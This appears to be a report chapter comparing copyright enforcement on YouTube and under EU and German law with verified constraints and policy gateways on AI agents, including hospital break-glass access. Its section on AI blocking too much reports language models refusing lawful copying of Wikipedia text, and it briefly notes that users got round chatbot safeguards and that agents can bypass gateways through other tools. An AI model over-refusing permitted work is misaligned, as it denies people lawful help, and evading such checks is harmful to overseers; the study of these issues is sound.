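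Owners choose beforehand what YouTube should do with matching videos, and can choose differently for each country:

- *Block* the video, so that nobody there can watch it.
- *Monetise* it, which means collecting revenue from advertisements shown with it.
- *Track* it, which means leaving it alone and collecting viewing figures.

Owners monetise more than 90% of claims, and by December 2024 they had earned over $12 billion this way. The uploader's video stays online, but the advertisements on a critic's hostile review may now pay the studio that made the film, even though fair use requires no such payment. The owner's choice makes no difference for some Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that the site blocks any Short of one to three minutes while a claim on it is active.

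A match doesn't show why the uploader used the work. YouTube also relies on owners to say which works they own and where, so a perfect match can still produce a false claim.

### From claim to takedown notice

A disagreement can go through five stages:

1. *Claim.* Content ID finds a match and applies the owner's choice. The claim usually affects only that video and not the uploader's account.
2. *Dispute.* The uploader objects, for example because the use is fair. The owner has 30 days to respond. If the owner drops the claim or does nothing, it ends. The owner can also go straight to a takedown notice.
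3. *Appeal.* If the owner upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the owner has seven days to respond.
4. *Takedown notice.* To keep the claim alive after an appeal, the owner must send YouTube a formal legal demand to remove the video. YouTube removes it and gives the uploader's channel a copyright strike. It can close a channel that collects several strikes.
5. *Counter-notice.* The uploader states, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. YouTube then restores the video within 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues.

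The last two stages come from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects platforms from liability for their users' infringements if they remove material promptly after a valid notice. YouTube designed the earlier stages itself.

The copyright owner who made the claim also decides the dispute and responds to the appeal. A studio can therefore reject a critic's argument that a hostile review of the studio's film is fair use. The critic has to risk a strike to force the studio to drop the claim or go to court. Burk and Cohen ruled out owners as gatekeepers for locked works because of this conflict of interest.

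YouTube holds a disputed video's advertising revenue and pays it to whoever wins, much as Yu suggested for uncertain fair uses. But a blocked video earns nothing, and a review of a new film can lose much of its audience if it is delayed even briefly.

### 2.5 billion claims

The table shows YouTube's published figures on these disputes for 2025, as reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

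| Stage | 2025 figure |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368, up 14% on 2024 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608, or 0.51% |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that reached the final stage | 10,698 |
| Final-stage claims that led to a lawsuit | Fewer than 1%, so at most 106 |

Only 4,454 copyright owners used Content ID that year, but they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. The site reserves the system for owners with large catalogues. Others mostly send takedown notices through a web form or use a simpler matching tool.

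The low dispute rate could mean that nearly all claims are right, or that few people bother to dispute the wrong ones. If 5% of claims were wrong and one in ten of the affected uploaders objected, YouTube would have processed 125 million wrong claims, but the dispute rate would still be about 0.5%.

Uploaders have several reasons not to object. A claim on a family video may do them no harm, while disputing it to the end could bring a strike. An EFF paper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online*, describes people who depend on YouTube for their audience. They accept the loss of advertising income, or avoid fair use altogether, rather than risk their accounts. The film-maker who chose his clips to suit the filter would also be missing from the dispute figures.

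Uploaders object much more often when they lose the whole video. They contested 9.9% of removals requested through the web form, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. A higher share of invalid requests may explain part of the difference, since YouTube judged that more than 6% of web form requests probably involved a false claim of ownership.

The 67% success rate doesn't measure errors either. People who object are more likely than others to have a good case. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* also explains that a dispute counts as a win for the uploader if the owner lets the 30 days run out. An owner with thousands of small claims may ignore a dispute it could have won.

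In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Keller (2021) treated the first figures, for early 2021, as evidence that "overblocking is real". Millions of successful disputes a year suggest a serious problem. But because copyright owners monetise most claims, a typical mistake probably takes an uploader's income without blocking the video.

A better way to measure errors is to upload material whose copyright status is known. *Out of Tune*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, describes such a test with several thousand private videos. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers found that the matching technology was advanced, and they blamed the wrongful flags on "copyright trolls", who claim music they have no right to. They attributed the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system, which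 work better for major labels than for independent ones.

The result shows that a dispute rate below 1% is compatible with a high error rate for some kinds of material. It doesn't mean that 45% of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims are wrong, because the researchers chose the test videos and ordinary uploads contain a different mix of music. The test also left out fair use, so it can't show how often Content ID flags a lawful review or parody.

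### Prince in the kitchen

In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, the case about the dancing child, a Universal employee, not a filter, picked out the video. Stephanie Lenz had posted it in February 2007, and it shows her children in the kitchen while Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" plays. Universal managed the rights to Prince's songs and had told an assistant in its legal department to search YouTube for them every day.

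The assistant looked for videos in which a song was recognisable and was the focus. He passed over videos with a second of music or a song barely audible in a noisy bar. Universal's guidelines didn't mention fair use. In the video, Lenz asks her 13-month-old son what he thinks of the music, which helped persuade the assistant that the song was the focus. Universal included the video in a takedown notice that listed more than 200 others.

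YouTube removed the video in early June. Universal objected to Lenz's first counter-notice because it lacked a proper statement about perjury. She found lawyers who would work for free and sent a second one. The video returned in mid-July, about six weeks after its removal.

Lenz then sued Universal for misrepresentation. A takedown notice must state a good-faith belief that the law doesn't authorise the use. Universal argued that fair use only excuses an infringement and so doesn't count as authorisation. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015, amended 2016) that the law does authorise fair use and that senders must consider it before sending a notice. No federal appeals court had decided the question before. It also held that someone in Lenz's position could seek nominal damages without having lost money.

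The duty to consider fair use is limited, because a sender who honestly believes that a use is unfair isn't liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. The majority left it to a jury to decide whether Universal's search for the "focus" of each video amounted to considering fair use. Judge Smith, who dissented on this point, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. He reasoned that people who know they haven't considered fair use also know that they have no basis for saying a use is unlawful. His approach would have given uploaders more protection, because they could have relied on guidelines like Universal's as evidence without having to prove what an employee believed.

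In their 2015 opinion, the judges wrote that the consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive", according to The TMCA's *Ninth Circuit Does a Two-Step in "Dancing Baby" Case*. They deleted this in 2016, along with their approving remarks about algorithms. WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) notes that they also narrowed their statement that failing to consider fair use would raise a question for a jury, saying only that the facts of this case did. The amended opinion therefore leaves open how much checking is enough and whether software can do it.

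*Lenz* gives copyright owners a reason to add fair use to guidelines like Universal's. But the ruling concerns the wording of takedown notices, and a Content ID claim is not a takedown notice. The ruling applies to a Content ID dispute on YouTube only if the owner sends a takedown notice, and by then the uploader has already objected at least once.

### Europe's duty to filter

European platforms used to be liable for infringing uploads mainly when they had actively contributed to the infringement. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive changed this for large, profit-making platforms that organise and promote users' uploads. The law now treats such a platform as making the works available itself. Unless it has a licence, it can avoid liability only by doing three things:

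- making its best efforts to get a licence;
- making its best efforts to keep out particular works, once their owners have supplied the information it needs to recognise them;
- removing a work promptly after a notice, and making its best efforts to stop it from returning.

Article 17 also prohibits these measures from preventing lawful uploads. Every member country must allow quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche on such platforms, and the platforms must offer a complaint procedure. Article 6(4) of the older directive, by contrast, relied on copyright owners to help users and left out quotation and parody.

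Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duties. It argued that platforms could comply only by automatically scanning every upload before publication, and that algorithms would block lawful speech. In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, decided in April 2022, the judges agreed that platforms would in many cases need automatic filters and that such filters restricted freedom of expression. But they upheld Article 17 because they found its safeguards sufficient.

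Those safeguards limit what a filter may do. IPPT's *CJEU* (2022) quotes the judges' warning that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. According to the CJEU's own summary, platforms cannot be required to block an upload if they would have to make an independent assessment to find it unlawful.

Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*, explain how the Court in its judgment, the European Commission in its guidance and an adviser to the Court reconcile filters with this standard, even though a fingerprint can't distinguish a parody from a pirated copy. They accepted that no available technology could reliably judge whether an upload was lawful. (AI models have since become much better at this, but still lack many of the facts.) A filter should therefore block only obvious infringements,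 which it can identify from the length of the match, its share of the upload and how far the uploader has altered it. Doubtful uploads should go online first, because letting people complain after a wrongful block is not enough.

The ruling didn't approve any particular filter or national law. Verfassungsblog (2022) points out that courts can still review both.

### Germany's presumption

Germany had already turned the distinction between obvious and doubtful cases into a test that software could apply. Its *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), the act on platforms' copyright liability, took effect that August. It presumes that an upload is lawful if the upload meets all of these conditions:

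1. It contains less than half of any other person's work. (Pictures are an exception, and people may use them whole.)
2. It combines that material with other content.
3. The borrowed part is *minor*, or the user has *flagged* the use as one that the law permits.

A minor use can't serve commercial purposes unless it earns only an insignificant amount. It also can't exceed 15 seconds of film or video, 15 seconds of sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes for a picture.

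These limits are coded defaults, and software can measure most of them. They are less rigid than a lock that enforced the word counts in the 1976 classroom guidelines, because someone who needs a longer excerpt can flag it. The flag is a claim about the excerpt's purpose, which the filter can't determine. The platform doesn't have to verify the claim before publishing the video.

The platform must keep a presumably lawful upload online until any complaint about it has been decided. It must tell the copyright owner about the upload, and the owner can then submit a complaint with reasons. An impartial human must decide the complaint within a week. Meanwhile the platform isn't liable for infringement, but it must pay the author a reasonable amount for the use. Under Content ID, the money usually comes from the video's advertising revenue instead.

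A platform must block a video until the complaint is decided if a trusted owner has had a person check it and declares that the presumption is wrong and that the video seriously harms the work's commercial value. Owners can also ask platforms not to apply the presumption to films or live sport until the first public showing or broadcast is over.

The act penalises misuse by both sides. Platforms must suspend owners who repeatedly make false demands for immediate blocking. If users repeatedly flag uploads wrongly, platforms must temporarily stop them from flagging.

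### Two uploads under the German act

Suppose a critic posts an unpaid five-minute review that includes a 12-second clip from a two-hour film, and a film lecturer posts a ten-minute lesson on editing that includes a 40-second scene from the same film. The studio has asked the platform to block the film, which finished its first run long ago.

| Test | Critic's review | Lecturer's lesson |
|---|---|---|
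| Less than half of the film? | Yes, about 0.2% | Yes, about 0.6% |
| Combined with other content? | Yes | Yes |
| Minor use? | Yes | No, because the scene is over 15 seconds |
| Does the user need to flag it? | No | Yes |
| Result | Goes online automatically | Goes online once flagged |

The critic doesn't have to do anything. When the lecturer uploads the lesson, the platform has to tell the lecturer about the studio's request, explain that the use must be legally permitted, and offer a way to flag it as such. The lecturer flags the scene as a quotation, and the lesson goes online. If the filter found the match only after publication, the lesson would stay up for 48 hours without a flag, giving the lecturer time to add one.

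The studio could complain about either video. The act shields the critic from liability for infringement while the platform considers the complaint. It doesn't protect the lecturer, because it covers only users whose borrowing is minor. The lecturer can act first and defend the choice later, as under fair use, but bears the risk of being wrong.

If the critic's channel earned substantial advertising income, the 12-second clip would no longer count as minor and the critic would have to flag it too. A critic who quoted an entire short poem couldn't use the presumption at all. The quotation might still be lawful, but the filter could block it, and the critic would then have to complain.

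Someone could also abuse the flag by adding a few comments to 50 minutes of the film. The video might stay online for a week, which would do little harm to an old film but could do a lot to a new one. It is therefore sensible to also let owners demand an immediate block, provided that platforms do suspend those who misuse this power.

### What the platforms changed

Brieske and Peukert checked whether eight platforms had adopted the German rules: YouTube, Rumble, TikTok, Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, SoundCloud and Pinterest. They collected 514 documents, such as terms of service and help pages, in four rounds between July and November 2021. They compared these documents with six duties in the act, including filtering, flagging and complaints.

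By late November no platform had fully complied. All eight had a complaint procedure, and most had a filter, but none clearly offered users a way to flag a lawful use before the filter blocked it. Facebook let people say they were entitled to use a work, but only after removing it. YouTube told uploaders about matches during its initial check and let them contest the result, though its help pages didn't make clear whether the video would then go online. Most of the changes Brieske and Peukert found gave copyright owners more access to filtering tools.

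The study covers less than four months of the act's operation, and Brieske and Peukert read the platforms' published rules without uploading any test videos. Some platforms may have had options they didn't advertise, and others may have been waiting for the ruling in Poland's pending case. Even if the software existed, the missing instructions were a failure, because a lecturer has to be able to find the flag to use it.

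Brieske and Peukert's best explanation is that the penalties are uneven. A platform that does too little to block infringing works may have to pay damages to the copyright owners. If it repeatedly blocks lawful uploads, a users' association can ask a court under the act to order it to stop, but the act gives the users themselves no specific claim. Brieske and Peukert doubt that general German law fills this gap, and suggest that public authorities may need to penalise platforms that ignore users' rights.

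## How verified AI constraints compare with DRM

A DRM lock and a provable limit on an AI system both apply a written rule before anyone can act. In May 2024, 17 researchers published a general plan for such limits. Companies and universities have since built something simpler, software that checks each of an AI agent's actions against formal rules. This software resembles DRM more closely than the plan does.

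### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't show that an advanced AI system is safe, because testers may miss a serious fault. For example, experts evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper calls for developers of high-risk systems to supply a quantitative guarantee instead, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

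The guarantee depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, as it does for the hospital drug cabinet. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and should be conservative where it can't be exact.

The plan ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. A weak specification is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. The strongest specification would encode everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to check, and only the top three of the 11 verifier levels give a strong guarantee.

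Even a perfect proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the drug cabinet's model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each request, a proof covering 1,000 requests guarantees only a 37% chance that the cabinet never exceeds the limit. The true chance may be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overdose.

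Dalrymple and colleagues expect specifications to be hard to write for systems with open-ended tasks, such as a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm, just as judges disagree about what counts as fair use. A measurable stand-in for harm may work until a capable system starts optimising for it. The researchers therefore suggest starting with narrower rules, such as one for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

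ARIA, a British research funding agency, runs a programme based on these ideas. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that timely international agreement on this has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. It is due to end in late 2027.

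### Checking an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts by calling *tools*, programs that do things like send an email or refund a ticket. A policy engine checks each call before it runs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made one generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Suppose an airline uses the engine to control a customer-service agent, which may refund only flexible tickets and flights the airline has cancelled:

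1. A traveller asks for a refund. The agent calls the refund tool and supplies the booking number, ticket type and amount.
2. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts the call.
3. The engine compares the call with the airline's rules, which are in a formal language called Cedar.
4. If a rule permits the refund, the gateway lets the call through. Otherwise it blocks the call. The engine logs the decision either way.

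Cedar blocks any call that no rule permits, as Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) explains. So a traveller whose mother has just died gets no refund on an ordinary ticket unless the airline has already written a rule for bereavement.

The airline can write its rules in plain English, and the software translates them into Cedar. According to AWS's documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning then flags rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This could presumably detect a rule that blocks every refund by mistake. It is much less likely to detect a missing exception for bereavement, because nothing in the rules indicates there should be one.

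The engine also needs reliable facts, and an agent asked to supply the ticket type may get it wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a research system that relies only on what real tools return and what the user writes, not on the agent's claims. It decides in microseconds without consulting a language model. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt a system that asks a language model to judge every tool call that would change something. In 250 simulated airline conversations, the rebuilt system made 347 extra model calls and increased the average running time by 74%.

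*VeriGuard* (2025) proves that its policy code is correct but uses a language model to extract the facts the code checks. The proof doesn't cover that extraction, so a correct rule can still produce a wrong decision. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks where information came from, even when the information passes through several agents. A company could use this to stop an agent from emailing a summary of a confidential file that another agent had read.

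Other designs make the rules less rigid. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that writes a new policy for each task from the user's request, shows the policy to the agent and gives a reason with each decision. The engine in *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, deny it or ask for confirmation.

### Which parts correspond

The table compares the components of DRM with those of the two kinds of AI constraint.

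| Function | DRM | Policy engine | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the rule | Rights expression language | Formal policy language, such as Cedar | Safety specification |
| Judges whether an act complies | Decision point | Policy engine | Verifier |
| Permits or blocks the act | Enforcement point | Gateway | Gatekeeper |
| Supplies the facts | Account, device and payment records | Tool results, user messages and details of the call | World model |
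| Chooses the rule | Publisher | Company that runs the agent, or software working from the user's request | Ideally the public, through deliberation |

Erickson and Mulligan drew part of this comparison in 2004. They called DRM "just the first wave" of technologies that would enforce the policies of organisations and governments. Companies were already using similar software to protect confidential documents and private data. But Erickson and Mulligan had people's use of computers in mind, not AI agents. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their plan with safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and bridges. The part-by-part match between DRM and AI constraints is therefore an inference from how the systems work.

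The inference is fairly safe for policy engines, because they and DRM systems both use ideas from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may open or change what. *VeriGuard* uses the term "enforcement points" for the places where its software intercepts an agent's actions.

DRM resembles guaranteed-safe AI less closely. A DRM system checks one request at a time while the user waits, whereas a verifier can prove in advance that no sequence of requests will break the rule. A world model also has to predict what will happen if the system acts, not just store facts. It could in principle estimate how a copy would affect a film's sales, which a DRM system doesn't attempt, but designers would still have to build an accurate model of the film market.

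### Proving the wrong rule

The lecturer's DVD player follows its rule when it refuses to copy 40 seconds of film. If someone proved that it would always refuse, the studio would know that the player works, but the rule would be no fairer to the lecturer.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a machine-checked proof establishes only that a statement follows from certain definitions and assumptions. It doesn't establish that the definitions describe the real program, or that the statement expresses what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have little reason to understate what proofs can do.

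One example uses the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. An AI tool translated the claim into formal mathematics and, without flagging the change, required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

In another study they cite, an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the software's basic checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. A third study found that specifications written by language models accepted some wrong outputs and rejected some correct ones. Other models asked to judge the specifications missed a quarter of the failures. When a correct output is rejected, the checker works as designed but the specification is wrong, as when DRM blocks a fair use.

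Policy engines have the same weakness. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns of its own rules that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing them on scenarios someone else has written.

### Cheaper proofs

Proofs are getting much cheaper. A newsletter, *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a tool called Cobblestone that attempts a proof in about 15 minutes for $1.25. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

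OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project in which software automatically converted engineers' existing *fuzz tests* into specifications. These tests feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. Because the specifications came from existing tests, no one had to settle a difficult question about what the software should do.

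The proofs cover 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could pass and still calculate the wrong answer. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a compression format follows the published standard, but people had already agreed on that rule too. Nobody has a test of this kind for whether a copy is fair or a grieving traveller deserves a refund.

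People's work is therefore moving from proofs to specifications. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when the company used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL, a mistake in something the proofs took for granted weakened a theorem. The team found most of the problems it reports only after building its own auditing tool. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, has people agree on what a program should do before an AI agent writes the code and a proof.

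AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a draft or find cases where two drafts give different results. The airline could use a model to generate awkward refund requests, and bereavement would probably be among them. This makes it much easier to find exceptions before a system is in use, but the airline still has to decide which to grant.

### When AI blocks too much

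Language models already refuse some lawful copying. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models to repeat text from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT models occasionally declined and mentioned copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles. The researchers called these refusals "overly cautious".

Refusals are hard to count because a model sometimes returns something other than the requested text without an explicit refusal. The Wikipedia study analysed such answers separately and left them out of its main rate. *SHIELD* (2024), a benchmark for copyright compliance, identifies refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and also measures how much of the original text appears in the answer.

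A model that never reproduces a protected novel may be withholding the text to comply with copyright, or it may not have memorized the book. To separate these two explanations, *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) compares how much models reproduce from copyrighted books and from books in the public domain. It counts passages over 160 characters, the limit that Germany's platform act sets for minor uses of text. It found that models differed greatly in how selectively they withheld protected text.

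These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how often current models make such mistakes. Public-domain text is also the easy case, because anyone may copy it for any purpose. A test of lawful quotation would have to tell the model why the user wants a copyrighted passage, such as for a review, and ask a lawyer whether the amount quoted was fair.

Even a low error rate can mean that most refusals are wrong. Suppose 1% of requests for text are unlawful, and a model refuses 90% of those and 5% of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would refuse 90 unlawful ones and 495 lawful ones, so about 85% of its refusals would be mistakes.

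A trained model's refusal is not a verified constraint, and users can often get around it by rephrasing the request. The measurements are therefore most relevant to constraints that rely on a language model to interpret a rule or classify a request.

Verified constraints can block too much for a different reason. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people's behaviour as a set of possibilities and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. They also discuss "conservative" rules, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. In the drug cabinet, a cautious model might assume that any patient could also have taken morphine brought from home. The verifier would then approve only smaller doses, even for the many patients who had brought none. The designers knowingly accept this over-blocking in exchange for a stronger guarantee.

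### Where the comparison fails

DRM mostly protects revenue, and if someone copies a film unlawfully, a court can award the studio money. No award can undo the release of a pathogen, so it makes sense to accept many more wrongly blocked requests on a DNA synthesiser than on a DVD player. But this difference depends on what the rule protects, not on whether AI is involved. The airline's refund policy protects revenue, like DRM, and the airline can usually recover a mistaken refund.

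People could also get around DRM, and much fair use probably survived because they did so unnoticed. Verified constraints are supposed to prevent this, and some evidence suggests they can hold up under attack. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into other verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. A policy engine also can't check an action that bypasses its gateway.

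This difference makes missing exceptions more serious for AI, because the better a constraint works, the less users can make up for exceptions its designers forgot. The film lecturer could download an unlocking program, but a doctor locked out of a well-verified drug cabinet has no such workaround. The designers can't leave a gap for the doctor either, because a thief or a malfunctioning AI system could use it too.

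DRM restricts what people do with things they have bought, whereas an AI constraint restricts what the system itself does. If an airline's AI agent can't issue a refund, the traveller can ask an employee, and no equivalent of section 1201 makes that illegal. Some AI constraints even protect the user from the agent, while a publisher's lock is designed to prevent wrongdoing by the user. *Sapien* builds its rules from the user's request, so that an agent asked to book a flight doesn't do something else.

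The difference matters less when people have no practical alternative to the AI system. If the airline has replaced all its customer-service staff with AI agents, a limit on the agents also limits the traveller. A blind reader who relies on an AI model to read books aloud loses access to any passage the model won't repeat, even if the developer meant to restrict only the model.

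## Fair-use designs applied to AI constraints

A verified constraint can have exceptions if its designers write them into the specification. The hospital drug cabinet could accept an emergency code, and the verifier would prove that no patient gets more than the morphine limit unless someone has entered the code. All four copyright remedies (coded defaults, scheduled exemptions, keys from a third party, and acting first with a dispute afterwards) can be written in as exceptions. Hospitals already have similar exceptions for patient records, and several researchers have measured how staff use them.

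### Breaking the glass

Hospitals restrict which staff can open which records, but they can't predict who will need what. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) notes that trainee doctors may change departments as often as once a week, and that overly strict rules can interfere with patients' care. Many hospitals therefore offer "break-glass" access, named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm. In a typical version described by the American Medical Association, the user enters extra login details and a specific reason, and the record opens. A security or compliance officer then monitors the access.

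In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, the computer scientist Dean Povey (1999) complained that security designers rarely consider the risk of refusing access. His prototype assumed that people who asked for access had a legitimate reason, and let administrators audit and repair the system when they didn't. Povey called this approach "optimistic security". Fair use works similarly, with a court reviewing the use afterwards.

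Countries differ on how much access hospitals may give staff to patient records. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* reports that clinicians in Wales had unrestricted access to shared records, with all use subject to audit. Sweden is stricter, and its privacy authority, IMY, fined seven healthcare providers between 2.5 and 30 million kronor for giving staff wider access than they strictly needed, according to its report *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*.

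### Use and misuse

Portuguese law lets only a defined group of health professionals see genetic information. In May 2009 a large hospital in Porto began enforcing this with a break-glass screen, which warned everyone else about the law and asked for a reason. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues report in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* that staff outside the group tried to open genetic reports 5,608 times up to December 2012, going ahead in 55% of these attempts and giving up in the rest.

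Staff gave urgency as the reason for 40% of the overrides. In another 27% they said they belonged to the authorised group, or should. They wrote their own reason for most of the rest, and about half of those reasons were that the user was the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, the fault lay mainly with the list of authorised staff. But the researchers didn't check the reasons against patients' files, and one of the three heaviest users had picked the same preset reason all 131 times. The abandoned attempts are just as hard to interpret. Some staff were probably only curious, while others may have needed the report but been put off by the warning.

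Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, found, however, that overrides at one hospital were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and many of the stated reasons so uninformative, that checking it for misuse wasn't feasible. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, write that hospitals have to check overrides for abuse, but that the volume of data makes it hard to tell by hand which were legitimate.

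These studies don't show what share of overrides were improper. The best evidence on misuse comes from a trial at a large American medical centre, where monitoring software caught 444 employees opening records without permission over seven months in 2018. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, report that 219 of them were emailed a warning the same night and the rest were not. Only 2% of the warned employees did it again, compared with 40% of the others. One author worked for Protenus, which makes such monitoring software, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. The trial doesn't include the total number of times staff opened records, so it doesn't establish a rate of misuse either.

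Reviewing accesses afterwards takes a lot of work. At Johns Hopkins, software analysed more than 30 million accesses a day, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018). In a simulation of a large hospital, Magnussen and Stavik found it unfeasible to audit every override. Review can also come late. McCann's *EHR audit catches snooping employee* describes a San Francisco pharmacist who had improperly viewed patients' records for a year. The hospital had to notify 844 people.

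Software can reduce the work by looking for innocent explanations, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record. Fabbri and LeFevre could explain over 94% of accesses at the University of Michigan's hospitals this way. But the hospitals' system logged more than 4 million accesses a week, so at that rate nearly 240,000 could still need checking. The software may also clear improper accesses, because one of its sample explanations is that the same employee had opened the record before. In the email trial, 313 of the 326 repeat violations by unwarned staff involved the same patient as the first violation, so this explanation would have cleared nearly all of them.

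### A request at 2 a.m.

Suppose an AI agent manages a hospital's patient records and a rule bars it from sending any of them outside the hospital. At 2 a.m., another hospital asks for the notes from an unconscious patient's last operation. The patient needs surgery at once, and the anaesthetist wants to know what went wrong last time.

Let *a* stand for any act the agent attempts, and let Out(*a*) mean that the act sends patient records outside the hospital. Without an exception, the rule is:

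Out(*a*) → ¬Allow(*a*)

In words, if an act would send records outside, the gateway doesn't allow it. With an exception, the rule has two parts:

Out(*a*) → (Allow(*a*) ↔ Valid(*a*))

(Out(*a*) ∧ Allow(*a*)) → Logged(*a*)

Valid(*a*) means that an authorised person has signed a credential for this patient, these records and this recipient, and the credential hasn't expired. The first line requires the gateway to allow the act if and only if there is a valid credential. The second requires the gateway to log every such act it allows.

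The double arrow ensures that the exception works. Designers who cared only about leaks might write Allow(*a*) → Valid(*a*), which forbids sending records without a credential. A gateway that refused every request would satisfy this rule, so the verifier would approve it even though no credential could release a record. The double arrow also requires the gateway to let valid requests through.

If the log server fails, the gateway can't obey both lines when a request with a valid credential arrives. A verifier can find this conflict before the hospital installs the system, but the designers have to decide whether the gateway should send the notes without a log entry.

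They also have to define Out(*a*) broadly enough. If the rule covers only email, the agent could send the same information through another tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends tying such rules to an act's effect, whichever tool the agent uses.

The formulas have no term for whether the other hospital really needs the notes. The designers could add a condition called Urgent(*a*), but the gateway would have to rely on what somebody typed, as the Porto system did. Van den Bosch (2008), who was chief information officer of a Belgian hospital, made the same point in *Dataprotection in Hospitals*. He wrote that a hospital can at best control who has legitimate access, but "you can never control legitimate use".

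### Four ways to answer the request

A coded default would let the agent send a few facts, such as allergies, blood group and current medicines, to any registered hospital without asking anyone. That would help in many emergencies, but it wouldn't include the operation notes the anaesthetist wants. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a more flexible default for patients who can't give consent. The system uses verified evidence to infer the kind of emergency, then releases the smallest relevant set of records. With either default, the agent would have to count what it had sent, as with the one-minute film allowance. Otherwise someone could collect every patient's allergies one request at a time.

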